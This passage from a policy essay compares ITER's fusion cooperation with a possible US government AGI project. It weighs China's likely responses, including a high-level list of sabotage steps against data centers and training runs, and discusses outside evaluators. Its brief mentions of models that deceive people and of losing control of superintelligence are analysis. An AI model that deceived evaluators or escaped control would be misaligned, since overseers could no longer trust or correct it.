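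ITER's own account of the visit, titled *60 years ago*, says that the Soviet Union could be this open because its hydrogen bomb had brought it level with the United States. That overstates Soviet strength, since the Americans still had far more warheads. Having the bomb probably made Soviet leaders more relaxed, but they also had little to lose by being open, because the experiments had been disappointing.

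Western governments took longer to open up their fusion programs. Some American officials suspected that Kurchatov's lecture was a trick to get naive physicists to reveal secrets, and some American scientists wanted to delay declassification because they expected to succeed soon. But the case for secrecy had become weak. Governments had already declassified much of the technology of fission reactors, which produced weapons material, while fusion reactors that could do so were still hypothetical.

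In January 1958 the British announced a record temperature in a machine called ZETA, but the claim was mistaken. ITER's *Sixty years ago* treats the embarrassment as a lesson in the harm secrecy does. Soviet physicists had to guess how the machine worked from newspaper reports, and they got it wrong.

In September, at a United Nations conference in Geneva, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union revealed their fusion work. The Americans and British had been sharing secrets with each other since 1956, according to Papers Past's *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies*, and now lifted the restrictions for everyone. The three programs turned out to be at about the same level, so each country had spent years guarding knowledge that the others largely had.

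### The British team in Moscow

The most admired design at Geneva was the American stellarator, which uses specially shaped magnetic fields to hold the plasma in a ring. Kurchatov was so impressed that he urged a colleague to build one instead of a new tokamak, a Soviet design that also sends an electric current through the plasma. Two other colleagues compared the designs and argued for the tokamak, and the Soviets went ahead with it.

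Ten years later, the Soviets reported that this machine, the T-3, had reached about 10 million degrees and held its plasma roughly ten times better than any other. Many Americans did not believe them. Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet fusion program, invited physicists from Britain's Culham fusion laboratory to bring their own instruments and check the results.

A team of five took five tonnes of equipment to Moscow in 1969, with what UKAEA's *Mission to Moscow* describes as top-level clearance. They cut windows into the machine and shone a laser through the plasma to measure its temperature. By early August they had taken measurements on 88 runs, according to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*, and had confirmed the Soviet figures. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* reported the results in *Nature* in November 1969. Princeton quickly converted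 its main stellarator into a tokamak, and laboratories in several other countries adopted the Soviet design.

This was an inspection of sorts, and the Soviets had asked for it. They stood to gain prestige and had little to fear, because even full knowledge of how the T-3 worked would not have threatened the country. They therefore avoided the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that monitoring which proves compliance also exposes a state's weaknesses. Inspectors checking a claim about a military AI system would expose many more of those weaknesses.

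### From a paper study to a joint design

The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to cooperate on fusion in 1958 and expanded their cooperation in 1973. Each country then sent the other about six scientists a year, though the Americans excluded most engineering from the visits. The exchanges were easy to stop, like the plan for a second Apollo-Soyuz flight, and none took place in 1980 or 1981, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

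A more ambitious study called INTOR, for International Tokamak Reactor, had begun in 1978 under the International Atomic Energy Agency. American, Soviet, European and Japanese teams worked on the same design problems at home, then met two or three times a year for several weeks to compare answers. INTOR was only a study, so it raised few security concerns. It also gave participants some idea of what a joint reactor would cost. Some estimated that building one together would cost about 70 percent more in total and take two years longer than building one alone. But if four partners split the cost evenly, each would pay less than half the cost of its own reactor.

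By the 1980s, money was a strong reason to cooperate. After a decade of cuts, the American fusion budget had fallen to about half its peak, and the next machine would cost well over $1 billion. The Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov proposed that the two countries build it together, and Mikhail Gorbachev took up the idea. It probably helped that the planners of his first summit with Ronald Reagan, in Geneva in November 1985, had few concrete agreements to announce. The summit's joint statement, published by the Reagan Library (1985), called for the "widest practicable development of international cooperation" in fusion.

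The White House fact sheet *Magnetic Fusion Research* (1985), issued the same day, shows why this seemed safe. Scientists in many countries already understood the basic science, practical fusion power was unlikely before the mid-21st century, and Western controls on exporting military technology would still apply.

Some American officials disagreed. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, thought the Soviets exploited open scientific contacts to get military technology, and critics pointed out that the powerful microwaves and particle beams in fusion machines could have military uses. Supporters replied that the partners could redesign a sensitive part or ask the Soviets to supply it. A supporter at the Oak Ridge laboratory noted that the Americans had learned how to make one of the best microwave generators from the Soviets.

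The four INTOR partners agreed in October 1987 to design the reactor together. According to Wilkie's *International Team Plans Fusion Test*, about 40 scientists would start work near Munich in the spring of 1988 on a three-year, $180 million project. The Americans had wanted to put the team at Livermore, one of their nuclear weapons laboratories. The partners did not commit to building the reactor, so each government could judge the design before deciding whether to pay for construction.

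### The United States leaves and China joins

The Office of Technology Assessment had warned in 1987 that the United States might commit to a long project and later back out, because Congress reconsiders spending every year. The United States did back out of ITER in 1998, amid worries about the cost and disagreements over the design. Europe, Japan and Russia, which had taken the Soviet Union's place, carried on and completed a smaller, cheaper design in 2001. They could continue because construction had not started and no essential part depended on the United States.

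The United States rejoined ITER in 2003. China and South Korea joined the same year, and India followed in 2005. Washington accepted China as a full partner in fusion eight years before Congress barred NASA from working with China directly. It probably treated fusion differently because most fusion research was already public, so China had less to gain by joining, and because China could contribute money and factories.

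The partners then argued about where to build the reactor. Russia, China and the European Union wanted Cadarache, in southern France, while the United States, South Korea and Japan wanted a Japanese site. They chose Cadarache in June 2005 after Europe made concessions to Japan. Japan got a fifth of the research staff positions, work on related facilities in Japan, and the right to name ITER's first director. The seven members signed the agreement to build ITER in Paris on November 21, 2006.

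### Why members send parts and share the know-how

Europe pays about 45 percent of ITER's construction cost and the other six members about 9 percent each. They pay mostly in kind, by making parts at home and shipping them to France. For example, European companies including Italy's Ansaldo Nucleare built the last of Europe's sections of the reactor's steel vacuum vessel, and Europe delivered it in October 2026 (World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026)). South Korea made the other sections.

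The Office of Technology Assessment had expected governments to prefer contributing in kind to paying cash, partly because exchange rates move and countries set their budgets on different schedules. The Soviet economy was also hard to connect with the others. Contributing in kind has political advantages too, since each government can spend the money on its own industry.

But members want to be able to build their own fusion power stations later, and a country that makes only magnets does not learn how to make the rest. The ITER agreement therefore gives every member access to the know-how the project produces. On the space station, by contrast, partners can connect their modules without explaining how they made them. According to the 1987 study, that approach would not work for a fusion reactor because the parts would be too tightly interconnected, and it would defeat one of the main purposes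 of working together.

ITER's members can share know-how this freely because none of them has much to fear from another's fusion reactor. An AI project on the same terms would give every member, including one that planned to leave, what it needed to build its own frontier model.

### Cost and schedule in 2026

In 2006 ITER's members expected to spend about €5 billion on construction and to finish in about ten years. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, €4.2 billion more than before (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*). Nobody has a reliable total, because each member pays for its own parts at its own prices. Outside estimates run as high as $65 billion, though the ITER organization disputes them.

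Under the schedule adopted in 2024, the reactor is due to produce its first plasma in 2033 or 2034, more than a decade late. Assembly has gone better recently. Workers installed the sixth of the core's nine modules in July 2026, almost six months early (World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026)), and the seventh in late November. The last two are due in the first half of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

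The partnership has also continued through the war in Ukraine. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported in September that Russia remained in ITER despite European sanctions, and that this had become awkward for the EU as fusion grew more important to the bloc. Russia's partners still rely on its technology, as they do with the space station.

### Did strong national programs make ITER possible?

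Someone who wants to nationalize AI first could argue, with good evidence, that strong national programs made each country a partner worth having. The Soviets contributed the tokamak, the Americans the stellarator, and the British a reliable way to measure a plasma's temperature. The leader of the American INTOR team said that the Soviets had produced their "fair share" of new ideas that Americans would not otherwise have had (Christian Science Monitor's *Geneva summit fuels hopes for tapping fire of the stars* (1985)). A committee of the National Academies judged the American, European, Japanese and Soviet programs comparable in size and recommended large-scale collaboration.

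However, this is an argument for being roughly equal, while Aschenbrenner argues for getting far ahead. If the Americans had been ten years ahead, they would have had less use for Soviet ideas and more reason to worry about giving away their own.

The history of fusion is also a weak argument for government ownership. Governments ran fusion research largely because few companies would pay for it. General Electric, for example, gave up its program after concluding in 1965 that an economical fusion power station was unlikely in the foreseeable future. Private companies have already put the United States at the front of AI, so the country would be a valuable partner even if it didn't nationalize them.

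### Did it matter more that the research was open and the payoff distant?

The other reading is that governments pooled fusion research only because they had dropped the secrecy and expected no military or commercial advantage soon. The best evidence is that they did not pool research on inertial confinement. In this method, scientists compress a tiny amount of fuel so quickly that it fuses before it can fly apart, much as it does in a hydrogen bomb. In 1987, when the United States was preparing to design ITER with the Soviet Union, much of its inertial research was still classified. It shared fusion research with its rival, but only the part with little military value.

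The partners probably could not have designed ITER together without first declassifying the research. But openness was not enough by itself, since 30 years passed between the Geneva conference and the start of joint design. The partners also needed a machine that none of them wanted to pay for alone, and leaders who wanted better relations.

Both superpowers declassified their secret fusion programs within about seven years, which offers some encouragement to people who favor nationalizing AI, since it shows that classification need not last forever. But they did so when progress was disappointing, and the American scientists who wanted to delay declassification were those who expected quick success. A government that took over frontier AI because it thought AGI was close would have the same reason to keep its work secret.

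Commercial interest in fusion may now be testing the partnership. On December 2, 2026, the European Commission announced a plan to put rules and financing in place by 2034 so that companies can build Europe's first commercial fusion plants. France had announced its own ten-year fusion strategy two weeks earlier (World Nuclear News' *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development* (2026)). No member has left ITER over this, but members become more likely to build the next machine on their own as fusion gets closer to making money.

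### ITER and the space station

| | ITER | International Space Station |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the rivals joined forces | 1988, before any of them had built such a reactor | 1993, after both had designed their own stations |
| What was at stake | Electricity, decades away | Prestige, jobs and the spread of missile technology |
| Secrecy | Research public since 1958; members share know-how | Civilian program separate from the military one; partners can keep their methods private |
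| Relations at the time | Cold War rivals whose leaders wanted a thaw | Friendly, after the Soviet collapse |

ITER shows that rivals can start a joint project without one of them collapsing first. This makes it more relevant than the space station to the United States and China, which would have to cooperate while still competing. The space station is more relevant in another respect, because Russia and the United States had to combine hardware and plans they had developed separately. A government that nationalized AI first and shared it later would face the same problem.

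Neither ITER nor the space station required a leader to give up a decisive advantage. The fusion programs were roughly level, and a country with a better tokamak could not use it to threaten the others. Keeping the space station to itself would not have given the United States a decisive military advantage either. The Baruch Plan is still the closest precedent for negotiating from a decisive lead, as Aschenbrenner wants.

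## How would China respond to an American government project?

Every plan for an American AGI project depends on what China does while the project is under way. Aschenbrenner expects the Chinese government to fall behind, realize it has lost, and negotiate. His critics expect it to speed up its own work, steal the American results, or attack the project before it succeeds.

China would probably respond to a declared project with more spying, faster research and tighter control over its own labs. An attack seems much less likely, at least in the early years. This is partly guesswork, because the Chinese government deliberates in secret. Some of the best evidence comes from 2026, when the US government took more control over American labs and China still agreed to talk about AI.

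### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Suppose the United States moves frontier AI research to guarded sites, vets the staff and pools the companies' chips. It might do this only to stop theft, but Chinese officials would know less about American progress and have reason to think it was getting faster. They would have to consider that the United States might intend to disarm them. Washington would then see any steps China took to protect itself as proof that the project was justified.

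AI makes the problem worse because it is hard to measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI the way intelligence agencies count planes or missiles, and that tests of what models can do are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same models and disagree about who was ahead. A secret cyberattack could also leave one side weaker than it knew, so both could enter a crisis expecting to win.

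In a pure security dilemma, two states each want only to be safe. Aschenbrenner's plan goes beyond safety. He writes that superintelligence might let the United States destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, and that Washington should use its lead to set the rules. Chinese officials could understand this correctly and still feel threatened.

### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises of the case for racing but argue that they are reasons not to race. One premise is that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, including the power to prevent nuclear retaliation. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. The case for racing depends on both, because without the first the United States could safely come second, and without the second it would have no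 reason to think that China was racing.

But a Chinese government that believed both things could not let an American project finish. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war:

- China does not realize what superintelligence would mean. This contradicts the reason for racing.
- The United States hides how close it is. China could watch its power use, supply chains, buildings and researchers, so this is unlikely to work.
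- China expects to win, and so has no need to attack. This requires a very close race, in which neither side could spare time for safety.

The last point is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to have a lead of perhaps two years so that it can use some of that time to proceed cautiously. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a lead long enough to allow this could also provoke an attack.

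Better security has a similar drawback. Keeping secrets from China is one of the main practical arguments for a government project, since the American lead disappears if Chinese spies can steal the project's work. But if China can't steal the work, it has more reason to turn to sabotage or force. Gathering the work in a few guarded places would also make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

Katzke and Futerman add two dangers that would remain even if China did nothing. First, a military advantage would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, because otherwise rivals would catch up or intervene, and people are most likely to lose control of AI when it improves that fast. Second, a system that could overpower foreign armies would also help whoever controlled it overpower the rest of their own country.

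### How well the argument holds up

The weakest step in the argument is from Chinese fear of an American project to a Chinese attack on it. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that China would start a preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and many policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a large program. Bombing data centers would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over research that looked harmless.

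The nuclear record also suggests that China would be more likely to steal from an American project than to attack it. The Soviet Union never attacked the Manhattan Project, but it stole the design of the plutonium bomb. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but did not, although it was far stronger than China. A Chinese attack on American data centers would be a bigger gamble, because China would be the weaker side.

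Still, the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a state might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly. They also worry that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war, since China claims the island and it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The danger of an attack would therefore probably grow as the project came closer to success, which is also when Aschenbrenner expects China to give up.

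The premise that governments understand superintelligence is doubtful too. If Chinese leaders do not believe superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage, they have no reason to race or attack. An American project might change their minds, and nationalization could then help create the race that was supposed to justify it. Chinese officials can dismiss a chief executive's talk of superintelligence as marketing, but they would find it harder to dismiss the US government's decision to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it in secret.

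The danger of concentrated power is a good reason for American citizens to oppose the project, but it may not deter the officials who would hold that power. China's leaders might not mind having more control over their own country either.

Katzke and Futerman's argument also applies when private companies race. As Harris and Harris argue, a private company on the verge of superintelligence would threaten China too. A government project would add a declared national purpose, more secrecy and perhaps a single target. How much these additions matter depends on how separate Beijing thinks the companies and the government are now.

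### When restraint makes sense

Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs. Many people instead describe an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

| | China holds back | China races |
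| --- | --- | --- |
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Let q be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better if q is more than one in nine. With these payoffs, a state needs only a little trust in its rival, so even far from perfect inspections could be enough.

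The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone, set here at 2. If it rises to 9, each side will hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust is enough. Katzke and Futerman keep the number low because they expect even the winner to face war, loss of control or tyranny. Aschenbrenner would put it much higher because he thinks a winner with a good lead could manage those dangers.

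They give another example that shows how hard restraint can be. In it, American officials think there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they do not. They consider these outcomes equally bad, so they will build it. To change their minds, an inspection system would have to reduce the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 percent.

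The same reasoning applies in Beijing. A declared American project would make China sure that the United States is racing, and China would then get a payoff of 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Even leaders who would much rather have an agreement would have a reason to race. A private industry leaves them less certain, since companies may be pursuing customers more than military supremacy.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

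Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect China to resist. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. None of them opposes competition with China. They imagine the project as a compound in the American desert, easily visible to satellites and staffed by top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese nationals. They write that China "would not sit idle" until the United States could dictate terms.

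They expect rivals to sabotage any bid for a monopoly on superintelligence, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state would start with the mildest methods:

1. spying on the developers' messages, devices and buildings;
2. covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often;
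3. open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants;
4. physical attacks on the same targets;
5. threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

The United States could bury its data centers, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. China could also threaten the sites before they opened.

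"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a standoff in which rival states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects is fairly stable and could lead to an agreement. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to let its rival see that a data center only runs consumer services. The threat of sabotage also gives the rival leverage to demand inspections. The paper suggests that states agree not to fortify data centers, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defenses, and that they put the largest ones far from cities.

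The threat of covert sabotage has a serious weakness as a deterrent, however. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it hides the saboteur. But engineers who mistake sabotage for a bug will fix it and carry on. Leaders might also mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage and retaliate. Open threats would deter more effectively, but they are also more dangerous.

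Private companies would not be safe from sabotage either, and they are currently easier to spy on. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to get into most of them. Poor security may even reassure Beijing, since a state has less to fear from a rival's work if it can see and copy it. A government project would remove that reassurance and might not offer inspections in its place.

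### Would one big project widen the American lead?

The argument for negotiating from strength assumes that a government project would put the United States further ahead. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Combining the companies' chips should speed up American work, and a bigger lead would reduce the pressure to race. But several effects could cancel this out:

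- China might combine its own labs too, and might do it faster.
- A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and, without competitors, less inventive.
- China might try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan.
- Stealing the model's weights would be harder, but China would try harder and perhaps start earlier.

Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that the United States would use a larger lead to be careful. If it had set up the project to beat China, politicians would find it hard to slow down at the critical moment, even if they had time to.

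Their best guess is that centralizing would intensify the race and barely improve America's chances of winning. They call this a rough note and say that anyone who is very confident centralization would be good is mistaken. They could be wrong if China has too few chips to respond, or if the United States merges its labs more efficiently than they expect. They think centralization would probably be bad overall, mainly because of the danger of concentrated power at home rather than China's response.

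They compare one project with several, which is a different question from whether the government is in control. A government could direct several competing labs without merging them, and the American measures of 2026 moved in that direction. This would not bring the speed that comes from pooling chips. It could still alarm China, so the United States might face some of the diplomatic consequences of a national project without getting a larger lead.

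### Is China already racing?

Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. They see no obvious sign in its public statements or behavior that it is trying to get there first, and they do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and dominance almost entirely to "US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from policies that favor speed.

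They also note that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. It has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They warn that China might start racing if it becomes convinced that the United States is racing.

This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because it consists largely of public behavior and other researchers' interpretations of it. A government racing in secret would try to look as if it weren't racing. Satellites could spot its largest data centers but couldn't show what they were used for.

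If Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not yet racing, an American project could do more harm, because it could prompt China to start. If they are wrong, the project would change China's behavior less.

### How Chinese analysts and officials describe American AI

According to an essay in The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts concluded from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and from the work of Anthropic engineers inside the NSA, that AI had become a core strategic capability for Washington and that the US government would not let a company's values override its demands. The essay lists other events that fit this view, including a former NSA director joining OpenAI's board and American chief executives comparing AI to nuclear weapons. It predicts that Beijing will see the Fable 5 episode more as further proof that the labs belong to a national security system than as a dispute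 about safety.

The essay does not name or quote these analysts, so it is hard to know how many there are or whether Chinese leaders listen to them. But their reading is plausible because much of it is true. They may overlook how hard Anthropic fought the Pentagon and how improvised the American measures were.

Chinese officials are more diplomatic in public. In November 2026 a reporter asked Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. She replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity, and that countries should not divide the field by ideology or form closed and exclusive circles (Zeng 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). The allied projects that Amodei and Belfield propose are the kind of circle she criticized, so Beijing would probably object to an international project of democracies almost as much as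 to a purely American one.

China has also set up an international body. On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says it aims to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders, and reports that Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presented the organization as an answer to the Global South.

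WAICO is evidence that China wants to help write the rules for AI, but not that it would accept limits on its own work. Its stated aims do not include inspections or restrictions on frontier models. The organization is outside the United Nations system, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing and Chinese officials say the UN should have the central role.

An American takeover could make Chinese models more attractive abroad. The Cairo Review argues that when Washington can suddenly cut off the best American models, other countries have more reason to use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Offering these models would be a commercial rather than military response to nationalization, and it could do lasting damage to international control because inspectors can't recall a model that thousands of organizations have already copied.

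### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. The Cairo Review attributes this mainly to Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking skills. If so, a private company's demonstration of a dangerous ability brought the governments together. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could reasonably see that as a reason to disclose little during the talks.

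China and the US held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, as part of wider trade negotiations (Global Times 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted more openness between the world's two leading AI powers, and the governments discussed a system for warning each other of AI incidents that threatened national security (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

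Trump and Xi approved both ideas at a summit in the United States later that month. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them an AI dialogue. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026), so the White House's name does not mean that the governments are negotiating about AI far more capable than people.

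Guo Jiakun, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, welcomed the dialogue. In Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), he connected it to a relationship of "strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and equality. Katzke and Futerman note that Chinese strategists use "strategic stability" to mean that each side remains vulnerable to the other. If Guo meant the phrase in that sense, he was describing the opposite of negotiating from strength.

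Talks between the US and China have produced modest results so far. In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would exchange methods for testing models before release and warn each other of serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that he made no commitment to slow development. As of mid-November, the next round was due that month, and neither government had explained who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

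China agreed to all this in September, after the US government had tightened its control over the labs, so soft nationalization does not rule out all cooperation. But a warning channel does not require either country to slow down or admit inspectors. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles after they set up a hotline in 1963.

### If Beijing already assumes state control

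Supporters of nationalization can reply that China's response is not a reason to avoid it. If Chinese analysts already regard American labs as part of the security state, an official takeover would only confirm their view. If China will race whatever the United States does, the United States gains nothing by holding back. Stalin, for example, started his crash atomic program before Washington had decided what to do with the bomb.

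A formal project might even make American intentions clearer. The same companies now sell chatbots, help the NSA and try to build superintelligence, so Chinese officials can't easily tell which data centers should worry them. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services so that nobody sabotages the wrong ones. A separate government project could help with that, and it would also make the rest of the industry look more like ordinary business. Similarly, NASA's separation from the military space program made it easier for NASA to work with Russia.

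This is a good argument for drawing a line between military and civilian AI, but the government could draw one without starting a project to build AGI. The line would also be hard to maintain, since the same models serve both purposes.

The claim that China already assumes the worst is harder to accept. Chinese leaders could believe that American labs work closely with the government without believing that the government has decided to win a race for military supremacy. If Rendall and colleagues are right about China's behavior, Chinese leaders have believed in this close cooperation without starting a race of their own. The Cairo Review's conditions for a Chinese takeover also include events on the American side, which suggests that Beijing's policy is not yet fixed.

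A clear signal is useful only if it reassures China. The USCC's call for a race to AGI is clear, and China would most naturally respond by racing. A project that began with published limits and an offer of inspections would send a different message, but none of the main American proposals includes both.

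## Is a government project easier to bring into an agreement than private companies?

States sign agreements, but the people running the labs and data centers have to carry them out. If the US government owned the country's frontier AI, the president could order the work to stop and let foreign inspectors in. To do the same with private companies, the government would first have to bind them by law.

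Public ownership would help most with a jointly owned project, because the government would already own something to contribute. It would help much less with limits and inspections, since governments regularly impose both on private companies. The secrecy around a government project would probably hurt an agreement more than the simpler ownership would help it.

### What each could promise

| An agreement might require | Government project | Private companies |
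| --- | --- | --- |
| A halt to training | The president gives an order | Congress passes a law, which companies may challenge in court |
| Inspections | Officials open their own sites | Officials need legal power to send inspectors onto company sites |
| Handing over facilities | The government transfers what it owns | The government has to buy them first |
| Payment to shareholders | None, if the government owns everything | Required for a takeover, arguable for a limit |

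The government project would probably have less of an advantage in practice. The government would have to pay shareholders when it took over the companies, so nationalizing first would move that cost earlier rather than remove it. Most of the American proposals would leave the shareholders in place anyway, so the government would still have to deal with them before it transferred anything to an international body.

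A president could stop a government project quickly with one order, but could also restart it with another, perhaps in secret. If a law had halted private companies' work instead, Congress would have to repeal it in public, and the companies' staff, investors and lawyers would notice if work resumed. A Chinese government that doubted American promises might reasonably trust the law more, even though it would take longer to pass.

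A government project's commitments would also bind only the project. Unless the government closed or absorbed every private lab, it would still need a law to stop companies from doing what the project had agreed to give up.

States have plenty of experience binding private companies to international agreements. IAEA inspectors visit reactors owned by private Japanese electricity companies. Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit ordinary commercial chemical plants. The American chemical industry's trade association helped work out the inspection rules and then lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty.

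Drug companies were much less willing to accept inspections for biological weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, partly to protect the companies' trade secrets. AI companies are probably more like drug companies than chemical ones, because much of their value lies in methods that an inspector could learn during a visit. But the United States also rejected the draft to protect the government's own biodefense research, so public ownership would not have solved the problem.

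### Competing companies as sources of information

Hadshar and Davidson, in their note for Forethought, point out that competing companies have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Something like this may have happened with Fable 5, as The Cairo Review cites public reports that Amazon's cloud business warned officials about a way to misuse the model. In a single national project, engineers who found such a flaw would work for the same organization as those who had missed it.

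Foreign governments also learn roughly what American AI can do when companies compete, because the companies announce new models, try to win customers and hire each other's staff. Some of these announcements are advertising, but competitors and customers can check them. However, several companies have more sites than one project would, so inspectors would have more places to watch.

### How secrecy could entrench a government project

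A government could run an AGI project fairly openly, as the United States has run NASA. But supporters want a national project largely because it would keep secrets from China, so officials would probably classify much of the work. No government has yet classified a whole frontier lab, so any prediction of what would happen is partly a guess, based on the atomic precedent and the events of 2026.

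Outside evaluators would lose their access or keep it on the government's terms. They would need clearances, which officials could revoke as they did Oppenheimer's, and they would report to officials instead of the public. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Evaluators who test only a finished model can miss these risks, and a classified project might never release a model for them to test.

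Researchers on the project would also mostly stop publishing. American and Chinese scientists now read each other's papers, so both countries have a similar idea of how people build frontier models. Negotiators would need that shared knowledge to decide what inspectors should look for. The Cairo Review essay argues that China would have to join any pause in AI development, and that keeping model evaluations classified is unwise as AI gets closer to improving itself.

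Many foreign researchers would have to leave. The government normally gives security clearances only to US citizens, and in June its directive shut Anthropic's foreign employees out of the company's own model. Some researchers would take their skills to a rival. Qian Xuesen, who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his clearance in 1950 after officials accused him of being a communist. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile program.

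Under a government project, the armed forces and intelligence agencies would build the models into their operations. A pause would then take away tools they used every day, and inspectors checking how they used them might see targets and war plans. Both would have strong reasons to oppose an agreement, even one that made the country safer.

The project's managers would also come to depend on it for budgets and careers. The Joint Chiefs demanded well-funded weapons laboratories as a condition for supporting the 1963 test ban, and the managers of an AI project could demand something similar. By then, most people who might argue for opening the project would be outside it and know too little about it to argue effectively.

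None of this has to be permanent. The superpowers declassified their magnetic fusion research within about seven years, and Soviet politicians overruled their generals on inspections in 1986. Private companies also keep some secrets. They already run models in classified systems, and the government tests some of their models against a secret benchmark. But their public products, foreign customers and staff without clearances make complete secrecy harder.

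### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him calling this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. He compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

In October the company announced that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reported that the six employees had company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see this information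 and publish their conclusions, and international inspectors would do a similar job.

METR's first results show what such access can produce. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. A rival government would want to know this and could hardly learn it by testing released models.

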